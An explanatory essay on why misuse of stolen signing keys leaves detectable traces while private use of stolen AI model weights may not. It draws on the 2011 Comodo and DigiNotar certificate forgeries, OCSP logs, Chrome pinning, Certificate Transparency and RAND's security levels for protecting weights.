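# Why misuse of stolen signing keys can be seen and use of stolen AI model weights may not be

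## What does a thief gain with a signing key, and what with model weights?

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to produce digital signatures, which other people's software checks to confirm who issued a message. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. A thief steals either one by copying it, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A stolen signing key is useful for deceiving other people, which requires a forged signature to reach their computers, whereas the thief can run a stolen model on their own machines.

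### How a signature works

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how US federal agencies should sign messages using a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. The signer's software runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The signer sends the message and signature together. The recipient's software recomputes the digest and tests the signature against it with the public key. If anyone has altered the message on the way, the digest changes and the test fails. Anyone can run the test, but only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes.

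RSA, one of the methods NIST approves, illustrates this with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a digest of 2, the signer raises 2 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. The recipient cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the digest. With numbers this small, an outsider could work out the private key from the public key in moments. Real keys replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from those.

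Verifying a signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not that they had any right to it. A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically as valid as the owner's, so verification alone can't reveal the theft. This is why NIST says the security of the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret.

### Certificates and login tokens

A public key is a number that doesn't show who owns it, so a browser connecting to a bank needs assurance that the key belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given website or organisation. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signatures browsers and other software trust. When a visitor opens the bank's site, the server sends its certificate. The browser checks the CA's signature against a list of trusted CAs that came with the software, compares the name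 in the certificate with the address the visitor wanted, and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser is the relying party in this exchange, the term for a browser, server or service that receives a certificate or token and decides whether to accept it.

With few exceptions, a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any certificate authority (CA) it trusts, so one compromised CA endangers even sites that never did business with it. An attacker who steals a CA's signing key, or gets the CA's systems to sign on request, as intruders did at Comodo and DigiNotar in 2011, can obtain a validly signed certificate for someone else's site. Here, "forged certificate" means any validly signed certificate issued without the consent of the owner of the name in it, whether through theft, deception or error.

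To profit from a forged certificate, a thief has to divert a victim's connection to a server the thief controls and have that server present the certificate. If the victim's browser accepts it, the thief can read passwords and mail while the victim sees the usual signs of a secure connection.

Login tokens follow the same pattern. Many services leave password checks to a separate identity provider. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call this arrangement federation and describe how the user logs in with the provider, which then sends the service an assertion, a verifiable statement about the user's account. The service verifies the assertion, opens a session and lets the user in. A login token is a signed assertion that the service accepts in place of a password. Anyone who holds the provider's signing key can forge a token for any account the key covers, without logging in. The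 intruders whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in 2023 to read other people's email. Unlike a genuine token, a forged one has no matching login in the provider's records. The thief also still has to present it to the service, on servers that belong to someone else.

### Revocation, and what a CA could learn from it

An owner who discovers that a key has been stolen can have it revoked, meaning that relying parties must no longer accept it or its certificate. A CA can announce a revocation in a list that browsers obtain and check, or through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser query the CA about the certificate it has just received. heise's *Schedule published*, a news article on OCSP's decline, reports that browsers sent such a query each time they set up an encrypted connection, which overloaded the CAs' servers and let CAs log people's browsing quite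 accurately.

Let's Encrypt, a CA, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 after running it for about ten years. The main reason, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025), was privacy, because the CA immediately learned which website a visitor at a particular internet address was opening. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists.

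A browser queries a CA about a certificate that it has just received. A browser that receives a forged certificate may send a query too, so a CA that examined its queries could learn something about where the forgery was in use. Revocation lists improve privacy because they don't show the CA individual visits, but they also deprive defenders of this evidence.

### What model weights are

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes weights as massive matrices, usually stored in the data centres where developers train and run their models. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. For a language model, the computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them through successive layers of matrices, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The developer doesn't have to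 check, sign or accept anything at any step.

Model weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. The standard treatment of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by other models. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (here the word fragments a model processes, not login tokens), or about 750 words. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for roughly 12 trillion words.

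RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information and more employees need to know it. A thief might also infer it from how the weights are laid out. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, calls weights the developer's accumulated investment "in a compact, executable form". A competitor who obtained them could reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

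### What the developer loses

Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, thinks the most obvious loss, commercial value, is not the largest. She puts more weight on the thief's ability to remove the safety training a developer added before release, and on the developer's loss of control over who uses the model and for what. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, made a similar case to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer that offers a model over the internet can monitor customers' requests for signs of abuse. Nevo argued that this monitoring no longer matters once a thief runs a copy independently, and that further training can strip out the model's refusals.

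Stolen weights also cannot be revoked. A CA can tell victims' browsers to reject a certificate, but a thief can run a copied model without needing any third party to accept it. RAND refers to at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer could probably run it more cheaply. Banerjee also expects the weights alone to reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee sees more value in a model that the developer has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research itself, a use that a thief would want to keep in-house.

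To help developers decide how much protection a model needs, RAND defined five security levels, according to the attackers that a system can withstand:

| Level | Attacks the system should thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
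| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

The task force has since drafted requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. While RAND stressed the cost of producing the weights and the ease of abusing them, the draft standard focuses on a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model is worth more inside the company than it earns from customers. A rival state that copied such a model could use it to build better ones. The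 draft's requirements include a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, intended to block a theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

### Theft, use and discovery

Accounts of security breaches tend to conflate three events that can be far apart in time: the theft, when someone copies the secret; the use, when the thief does something with it; and the discovery, when the owner or anyone else finds out about either. In the SolarWinds hack, intruders hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they had chosen. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become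 public.

A thief with a stolen signing key first computes a forged signature in private, which is as hard for others to observe as running a model in private. The thief then presents the signature to a relying party, which gives others their first chance to notice the misuse. They may then be able to trace it back to a theft that nobody saw. Using stolen weights doesn't require presenting anything to anyone, so if the developer misses the copying, it may not get a second chance to detect the theft.

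A forgery can leave many traces and still go undetected. A trace is a record or observable effect that misuse leaves behind, whether or not anyone looks at it. A service may log every token it accepts but employ nobody to read the logs. According to Aas, Let's Encrypt deliberately did not retain what OCSP queries revealed about visitors, so those traces disappeared almost immediately.

The case for a contrast between keys and weights rests on two separate observations. RAND writes that attackers who can forge credentials must choose when to do so, because each use raises the chance of detection. It adds that they could still easily use the ability 10,000 times a year, which suggests that the added risk per use can be small. RAND is discussing forged credentials as a way to reach the weights. The trade publication SecurityWeek, writing about the RAND report, said that weights "could be stolen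 and misused without anyone being aware".

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) compares the theft of keys and weights, but does not address whether anyone would notice the use of stolen weights. It examines whether an attacker can recover weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, a technique that cryptographers developed for extracting keys. It finds that the methods transfer poorly, partly because the arithmetic in AI models mixes its inputs much less thoroughly than a cipher does, and that full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open challenge.

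Together, the observations from RAND and SecurityWeek imply that misuse of a stolen signing key leaves traces with other people, while private use of stolen weights leaves none. The claim depends on the use being private. Banerjee points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state published the stolen weights or sold access to them, but that a state has diplomatic reasons to hide its theft of a leading American model. States, the thieves developers fear most, therefore have the strongest motive to keep a stolen model to themselves.

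## How were the forged certificates of 2011 discovered?

In 2011, intruders obtained forged certificates from two CAs, Comodo in March and DigiNotar in July. Comodo spotted the forgeries itself and revoked them before the intruder had used them on a victim, as far as anyone knows. DigiNotar spotted forgeries too, but it missed one for Google's sites, and an attacker used that certificate for more than three weeks to intercept the connections of people in Iran. A warning in an Iranian user's browser revealed the attack. Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, played no part in either discovery because engineers built it later, in response to the DigiNotar attack.

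### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo let partner companies order certificates through accounts on its systems. On 15 March an intruder broke into one partner's account, created a new username on it and ordered nine certificates. In its *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011*, Comodo (2011) wrote that the intruder seemed to have arrived with a list of targets. Three of the certificates were for Yahoo's login page. The other six were for Google's home page, Gmail, the login pages of Skype and Microsoft's Live service, Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, and "global trustee", which isn't a web address.

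According to *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Comodo's systems issued the nine certificates between 6 and 8 pm, and Comodo discovered the attack almost immediately through an internal check. It then revoked all nine.

Comodo could confirm that the intruder had collected one of the nine certificates, but not the other eight. The one it could confirm was a Yahoo certificate that appeared on a live website in Iran. When someone first tested it, Comodo's OCSP server replied that it was revoked, and the website soon went offline. Apart from tests by Comodo and the companies it had warned, the server received only two queries about the nine certificates, one from the intruder's internet address and one from an address close by. Mozilla took this as a sign that nobody had used the certificates in an attack. It also noted that an attacker might block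 OCSP queries, but neither company found evidence of blocking.

Mozilla did not want to rely on revocation alone, so it built the serial numbers of the forged certificates into Firefox, which would then reject them without an online check. It released the update on 22 March. Mozilla did not disclose the incident before then because it feared that attackers would block the update, and it later said that staying silent was the wrong decision.

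### What DigiNotar found in July

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed events from about 400 disk images. The intruder got in on 17 June through web servers running outdated software, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and produced the first 283 forged certificates on 10 July. One of them was a wildcard certificate for google.com, valid for every address ending in that name, including Gmail's.

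DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates its systems had issued with the company's administrative records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), states that DigiNotar found and revoked 128 forged certificates that day. It revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July.

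These add up to 332 certificates, but the logs on the CA servers listed 531. The intruder had deleted records, and the google.com certificate that the intruder later used was missing from DigiNotar's database. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found its serial number only in a deleted file that they recovered from a server. A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it, but DigiNotar's logs recorded the names on certificates and not their serial numbers. An employee who read the logs closely might have noticed an unexplained certificate for Google but would not have had the serial number needed to revoke it.

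By the end of July, DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the incident, and the company told the public nothing. A press release from its owner, Vasco, quoted in Slashdot's *Diginotar Responds To Rogue Certificate Problem*, said an external audit had concluded at the time that all the forged certificates were revoked. DigiNotar had one sign that somebody was trying them out. On 28 July it discovered that a computer in Iran had sent an OCSP query about a forged certificate. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had begun checking a forged Yahoo certificate on 10 July, less than two hours after making it.

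### Neither intruder is known to have taken a key

Both CAs kept their signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that produce signatures on request and are designed not to release the key. Comodo reported that the intruder had not compromised the keys in its modules. The intruder instead placed orders for certificates, which Comodo's own systems signed.

The DigiNotar intruder went further and took over the servers that sent requests to the module. An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN before the module would sign with it. But several keys were already active because DigiNotar's software used them to sign revocation lists automatically, and the intruder could use them to sign certificates too. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found traces suggesting that the intruder may have tried to use the module directly, but they could not check because the module stored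 its logs only briefly and erased them whenever someone switched it off. They reported no evidence that the intruder had stolen a private key.

Comodo's internal check and DigiNotar's routine test both detected certificates that the CA's own systems had issued. A thief with a copy of the key could have signed certificates on a private computer, and neither check would have detected them. They could then have been detected only when the thief presented one to a victim's browser, which is how the Google forgery was discovered.

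### The warning in Chrome

DigiNotar's OCSP server received its first three queries about the google.com certificate on 30 July, from an address that the intruder had also used during the break-in. Queries began to arrive in large numbers early on 4 August. When people in Iran tried to open Google's sites, an attacker diverted them to an impostor server, which presented the forged certificate. Browsers that made only the standard checks accepted it, because a CA they trusted had signed it and the name matched the site.

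On 28 August, a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted on a Google support forum under the heading "Is This MITM Attack to Gmail's SSL?" In a man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack, someone secretly intercepts traffic between two parties and reads or alters it. Google's Chrome browser had blocked his access to Google and shown him a certificate warning, and he posted the certificate's details. Other users reported similar warnings.

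News of the forgery became public on 29 August. Mozilla wrote in *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate* (2011) that it learned of the forgery that day. The German government's computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart, which told DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 19:09 that evening. By then the certificate was 50 days old, and the mass interception had lasted 25 days.

The discovery depended on a user who happened to have Chrome and asked about its warning. Chrome was hard to get in Iran, and commenters on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US export laws stopped Iranians from downloading it.

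### Why Chrome rejected a valid certificate

Chrome caught the forgery through pinning, which means building into software a list of the only keys or CAs that it will accept for a given site. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on a Chrome engineer's blog, announced the feature for most Google sites in May 2011, two months after the Comodo incident. It works as follows:

1. The server sends the browser a chain of certificates. The first names the site, and each later one belongs to the CA that signed the one before.
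2. The browser makes its ordinary checks of the signatures, the CA and the site's name.
3. If the site is pinned, the browser also computes a hash of each public key in the chain and looks for it in the built-in list.
4. If none of the keys is on the list, the browser breaks off the connection.

The forged google.com certificate passed the second step but failed the fourth, because Chrome's list for Google contained keys belonging to Verisign, Google Internet Authority, Equifax and GeoTrust, but not DigiNotar's. Ordinary checking accepts a certificate from any trusted CA, whereas pinning accepts only the few CAs that the site uses, so a break-in at any other CA no longer helps an attacker.

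The list identifies keys rather than names, so an attacker can't get past it by using a CA's name. The DigiNotar intruder made 21 certificates with the name "VeriSign Root CA" and 40 with "Equifax Root CA", but those names would not have passed Chrome's check. The engineers hashed keys instead of whole certificates because CAs often reissue their own certificates with the same key but new dates or other details, and a list of certificate hashes would keep going out of date.

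In the mailing-list discussion *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, Palmer (2011) credited pinning with uncovering the affair and explained that Chrome also gave users no way to dismiss the warning and continue to the impostor site. The attacker could still block their access to Gmail but could not read their mail.

Pinning was much more precise than watching for certificate changes. One reader who commented on Google's post had been using a Firefox add-on that warned whenever a site's certificate changed. For weeks it had given many warnings about Google's sites, and the reader had suspected that Google's servers were just using different certificates.

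Chrome's designers deliberately made one exception, which let CAs installed on the user's computer override the pins. Some employers and antivirus products install such CAs to inspect encrypted traffic. An attacker who could install one on the victim's computer would not have triggered the warning.

### What became of pinning

Built-in pins protected only the sites that Chrome's engineers had added by hand. The engineers invited operators of large, high-security sites to contact them, and by September 2011 they had added the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. Langley (2011), a Google engineer in the same mailing-list discussion as Palmer, called built-in pinning a "crappy, dangerous solution". He said it was possible in Chrome only because Google could send out a corrected version of the browser very quickly if something went wrong.

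*Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2014), usually shortened to HPKP, later proposed opening pinning to every site. A website would tell each visitor's browser which keys to expect on future connections, and the browser would store them and reject any chain that didn't include one. This removed the need for a central list, but it didn't protect a first visit, when the browser had no stored keys to check the certificate against.

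HPKP also made it easy for a site to lock out its own visitors. Suppose a site tells browsers to accept only a certain key for a year, then loses control of that key after six months. Returning visitors' browsers will reject the replacement key, and the site can't correct the instruction because those browsers won't connect to it. Palmer had described this danger in 2011, when he and his colleagues were drafting the idea. Chrome and Firefox both adopted HPKP and later removed it.

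Developers can still build pins into their own browsers and apps, where they control both the software and the service it connects to. But Gamache and Wall, in *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, now conclude that pinning creates much more risk than reward in nearly all cases.

### Counting the victims

The forum post revealed the attack but not its scale, which Fox-IT worked out from DigiNotar's OCSP logs. Each time a victim's browser queried DigiNotar's server about the forged certificate, the server logged the certificate's serial number, the time and the sender's internet address.

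Hoogstraaten and colleagues went through about 27 million queries logged between 1 May and 30 August. They picked out those for the google.com certificate and looked up the likely location of each address that sent them. These queries came from 298,140 distinct addresses on 143 networks, and four Iranian networks accounted for 60% of them.

The two Fox-IT reports give different figures for Iran's share. Prins put it at more than 99% of addresses, while the final report gives 95%. The 95% appears to be a share of queries, of which 634,665 out of 665,974 came from Iran. The final report also mentions about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be only 2% of all addresses. Many of these belonged to services that route users' traffic through another country, so some of their users were probably in Iran too.

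Those foreign addresses also helped the investigators work out how the attacker had diverted the traffic. Someone intercepting data on Iranian cables should not have been able to divert connections that left the country through an encrypted tunnel, but the victims' computers would normally still have used a local server to look up Google's address. Fox-IT concluded that the attacker had most likely planted false answers in those lookup servers, a technique called DNS cache poisoning. Planted answers expire after a set time, which would explain why the number of queries repeatedly rose and then suddenly fell.

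DigiNotar had been collecting this detailed evidence since the attack began, but did not act on it for more than three weeks, until outsiders raised the alarm. Its server received hundreds of thousands of queries about a serial number that did not appear in the company's records, and each time it replied that the certificate was "good". This reply complied with the OCSP standard, which, as Abalea (2011) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion, defined "good" to mean that a certificate was not revoked, not necessarily that the CA had issued it.

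### Searching for other forgeries

Fox-IT then used OCSP to look for forgeries that nobody had identified. From 30 August it compared incoming queries with DigiNotar's list of valid certificates and watched for unknown serial numbers, unusual volumes and unusual senders. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed its OCSP server's default reply to "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's records, which protected users who received a forgery even if DigiNotar didn't know about it.

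In the older logs, Hoogstraaten and colleagues found eight more unknown serial numbers that the server had declared good. Each had drawn between 1 and 231 queries, compared with more than 650,000 for the google.com certificate. Four of the eight also appeared in databases of serial numbers from DigiNotar's CA servers. The investigators thought these certificates might have been used for smaller attacks or for the intruder's own tests, but they could not match any of the numbers to a website. Prins had raised the more innocent possibility that security researchers were sending made-up queries. A mass attack could be seen clearly in the logs, but an attack on a few selected people was harder to establish.

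### How far to trust the count

The figure of 300,000 victims spread quickly after the interim report, as did criticism of it. The security blogger Cem Paya, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")*, called the exercise a "half-baked attempt at forensics" that gave a very limited picture of the people affected. The blog's author agreed that the method had flaws but asked Paya for his own estimate, as a number or a range.

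Fox-IT's final report more cautiously calls the number of addresses a very rough approximation of the number of users. Several people can share one address, as in an office, which would make the count too low. One person can also use several addresses over a few weeks, which would make it too high. The logs also miss users of older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6, which sent no OCSP queries. Nobody has published the data needed to work out whether the count is too high or too low overall.

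A careful attacker could also have kept victims out of the logs. Someone who controls a victim's connection can block the OCSP query, and browsers at the time generally accepted a certificate if no reply came. After the Comodo incident, Mozilla had considered telling users to make Firefox require a reply, but feared this would break a significant part of the legitimate web. Browsers also found the OCSP server through an address in the certificate, which a thief with a copied CA key could leave out.

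Fox-IT's main conclusions, that the attack was very large and aimed almost entirely at Iran, would hold even if the true number of victims was half or twice the estimate. According to Dark Reading's *Comodo Hacker Takes Credit For Massive DigiNotar Hack*, the security company Trend Micro separately found that users on more than 40 Iranian networks had encountered DigiNotar's forged certificates.

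### Would the same evidence exist today?

Much of this evidence would not be available today, because CAs no longer have to offer OCSP. Let's Encrypt switched off its service in August 2025. The Greek CA HARICA announced in its *Important Notice* that certificates issued from 2 March 2026 would no longer contain an OCSP address by default. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

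Browsers have also changed how they check for revoked certificates. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in Certificate Transparency logs, updates it every 12 hours and checks certificates against it on the user's own computer. Mozilla introduced the system on desktop computers in Firefox 137 and said it would stop OCSP queries from version 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Android users got the list with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). Chrome also distributes a list, but Mozilla calculated that it covers only about 1% of revocations.

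Besides protecting users' privacy, a complete list works even when an attacker blocks the connection to the CA. But it can contain only certificates that somebody has already revoked. If DigiNotar's google.com forgery appeared today, a browser relying on such a list would find no entry for it and connect, just as browsers did in 2011 after the server replied "good". This time, however, the CA would receive no query and so have no log for investigators to examine. DigiNotar's emergency measure of rejecting every unknown serial number would not work either, because a CA can't list a serial number it doesn't know.

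Some certificate authorities still run OCSP services. GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) shows that the company was repairing faults in its service in April 2026, and DigiCert has told customers that its service will continue unchanged while it reorganises its revocation lists. Queries from software that still uses OCSP could reveal that a forged certificate was in circulation. They would no longer support an estimate like Fox-IT's of the number of victims, because they would omit anyone whose browser checks a local list.

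## How does Certificate Transparency expose a forged certificate?

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates CAs have issued. Website owners use it to find certificates that somebody else has obtained in their name. Engineers at Google designed it in response to the DigiNotar attack, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published its specification as RFC 6962 in June 2013. Unlike Chrome's built-in pins, CT covers any site with a publicly trusted certificate. By April 2025 the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates, according to Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs.

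### The route of one certificate

Suppose a shop wants a certificate for shop.example. The process runs as follows:

1. The shop applies to a CA, which checks that the applicant controls the name.
2. The CA signs a precertificate, a draft containing the name, public key, serial number and dates of the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends the draft to two or more logs.
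3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log's digital signature on the entry and the time. With it the log's operator promises to publish the entry within a fixed period.
4. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop.
5. A visitor's browser receives the certificate from the shop's server and makes its usual checks of the CA's signature and the name. It then verifies the timestamps, using a built-in list of the logs' public keys, and refuses the connection if there are too few.
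6. The log adds the entry to its public list. A monitor, a service or person that watches the logs for particular names, finds the entry and alerts the shop.

The shop then has to compare the alert with its own orders, because a forged certificate looks just like a genuine one in a log, and usually only the owner of the name knows which certificates it asked for. If the shop didn't order this one, it can ask the CA to revoke it. The log entry includes the serial number, which DigiNotar needed in July 2011 to revoke the forged Google certificate but didn't have.

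The browser can check the timestamps without contacting anyone because they arrive inside the certificate. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) gives two reasons why browsers don't ask a log directly whether it has published the certificate. A busy log may take a while to make a new entry available, and asking would tell the log's operator which site the visitor was opening. OCSP had the same privacy problem.

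### How many timestamps Chrome demands

Chrome requires timestamps from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for one valid for longer. At least two of the logs must belong to different operators. Chrome also keeps a list of the logs it recognises, and at least one timestamp must come from a log that is still in good standing when the browser checks. Safari and Firefox also require at least two logs.

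A server can also send the timestamps separately while it sets up the connection. Chrome also accepted them inside an OCSP reply until version 148 in May 2026. By then, fewer than one in ten million connections used this method, according to DeBlasio (2026), writing for Chrome's CT team in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*.

### Proving that a certificate is in the log

A timestamp is only the log operator's promise, so others need a way to check that the operator has kept it, preferably without downloading billions of entries. RFC 6962 makes this possible with a Merkle tree, which condenses a whole list into a single hash by combining hashes in pairs.

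In a log with eight certificates, for example, the software computes a hash of each one, H1 to H8. It joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H1–2, then does the same with the other pairs to get H3–4, H5–6 and H7–8. It combines these four hashes in the same way to get H1–4 and H5–8, and combines those two to get H1–8, the tree head, which the log signs and publishes. Changing a single character in certificate 5 would change H5, then H5–6, then H5–8 and finally the tree head.

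Now suppose someone who has certificate 5 and the signed tree head wants to know whether the certificate is in the tree. The log supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes:

| Step | The checker has | The proof supplies | Hashing the two together gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H5, computed from the certificate | H6 | H5–6 |
| 2 | H5–6 | H7–8 | H5–8 |
| 3 | H5–8 | H1–4 | H1–8 |

If the final result matches the signed tree head, certificate 5 is in the tree. A dishonest operator can't make up three hashes that would let a missing certificate pass, because the operator would have to find inputs that produce a hash fixed in advance. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with the hash functions logs use.

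Each hash in the proof takes the checker up one level, and each extra level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. Three levels hold 2³, or 8, and thirty levels hold 2³⁰, or about a billion. A proof for a log of that size needs 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hashes of all the certificates would take up more than 30 gigabytes.

### Catching a log that rewrites its past

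An inclusion proof shows only that a certificate was in the log when a particular tree head was issued. An operator who wanted to help a forger might publish a forged certificate on Monday and delete it on Tuesday, hoping the owner's monitor had not read it yet. Monitors guard against this by keeping old tree heads and asking for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

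Suppose the log had six certificates on Monday, so that its tree head was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6 together. By Tuesday it has eight. The log supplies H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8, and the monitor makes two calculations:

- It hashes H1–4 with H5–6. The result must match Monday's tree head.
- It hashes H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8, then hashes H1–4 with that. The result must match Tuesday's tree head.

If both match, Tuesday's list is Monday's six certificates in the same order, followed by two new ones. If the operator had removed or replaced certificate 3, the new tree would have a different H1–4, and no single value would satisfy both calculations. The operator can still delete the entry, but the monitor would then hold two tree heads, both signed by the log, that nobody can reconcile. Even for a log of a billion certificates, the proof is only about 30 hashes long.

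### The forger's choice

Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from the logs, even if the CA's signature is valid. An intruder like DigiNotar's would therefore have to send a forged google.com certificate to the logs for these browsers to accept it. The logs would publish it under that name, where Google's monitors could find it.

A thief who has copied a CA's signing key faces the same choice. The internal checks at Comodo and DigiNotar would have missed such a thief's certificates, but CT can expose them because a CA's key can't produce a log's signature. Logs accept a certificate from anyone if a recognised CA's key has signed it, so the thief can submit the forgery without the CA's help, but submitting it makes it public. A CA that finds a logged certificate with its own signature but a serial number missing from its records has strong evidence that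 someone else has its key or has tampered with its systems.

However, publication doesn't block an attack, because browsers accept a logged forgery until somebody notices it and has it revoked. A forger can publish the certificate and try to finish before that happens. Under the original CT rules, which gave logs 24 hours to publish, Google could have seen the DigiNotar forgery more than three weeks before the mass interception began. But a forger who knew the rules would obtain the certificate only once everything else was ready. A long interception like the one in Iran would be hard to sustain, but one lasting a few hours might succeed.

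A log entry also doesn't show whether anyone has used the certificate, or against whom. DigiNotar's OCSP records gave investigators a rough count of victims, and CT has no equivalent.

### Symantec's certificates for Google

In 2015, the logs exposed a certificate for Google's domains that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Thawte, a CA brand owned by the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com at about 19:20 GMT on 14 September. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google discovered it through CT, in logs that Google and the CA DigiCert operated.

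The certificate was an extended validation certificate, for which CAs are supposed to check the applicant's identity especially thoroughly. Chrome had required CAs to log these certificates since 1 January that year. Symantec told Google that the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google added its public key to Chrome's list of revoked certificates. Four days after the event, Somogyi and Eijdenberg wrote that they had no reason to believe users had been at risk. By the next day, Symantec had dismissed staff over the incident, according to *Pre-cert misissuance*, Markham's (2015) post to a Mozilla mailing list.

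Symantec then investigated and counted 23 test certificates for names belonging to Google, the browser maker Opera and three organisations it did not identify. *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*, a news summary by itwbennett, reports that Google soon found more that Symantec had missed and demanded that Symantec disclose every certificate it issued from then on.

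The case shows that an outsider could find a certificate that the domain's owner knew nothing about, and that the CA had undercounted its own mistakes. It doesn't show how CT would perform against a thief who was trying to avoid it, because the certificates came from careless tests by employees. In 2015 a thief could easily have avoided CT by forging an ordinary certificate, since Chrome's rule covered only extended validation certificates. Chrome closed that gap in 2018 by extending the rule to all newly issued, publicly trusted website certificates.

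### When CT can fail

CT depends on log operators publishing every entry for which they sign a timestamp, and an operator could fail to do so. Hardenize, a company that monitors website security, points out that a CA and two log operators could in theory collude to produce a certificate that browsers accept and nobody else can see. If the CA ran one of the logs, it would need only one other operator. A government might compel all of them to collude if they were in the same country. An attacker might also break into several logs through a single flaw, because most logs run the same software.

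An operator might also keep two versions of a log, showing the victim a tree that contains the forgery and everyone else a tree without it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks, so people who had seen different versions would discover the deception only by comparing their tree heads. Apple therefore bars logs from presenting conflicting views of the tree to different parties. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* provides for testing whether a log is append-only and consistent "from every point of view".

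Anyone who has a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof for it. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), failure to supply one is evidence against the log. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that Chrome's engineers run to check for missing certificates and inconsistent trees in near real time. They aim to respond to any incident within 24 hours. The failures that Cloudflare lists were accidents. In one type, a hardware fault or cosmic ray flipped a single bit, and the log became permanently inconsistent and lost its recognised status. Checks strict enough to catch one wrong bit would make deliberate tampering risky, although they can't expose a timestamp that only the victim sees.

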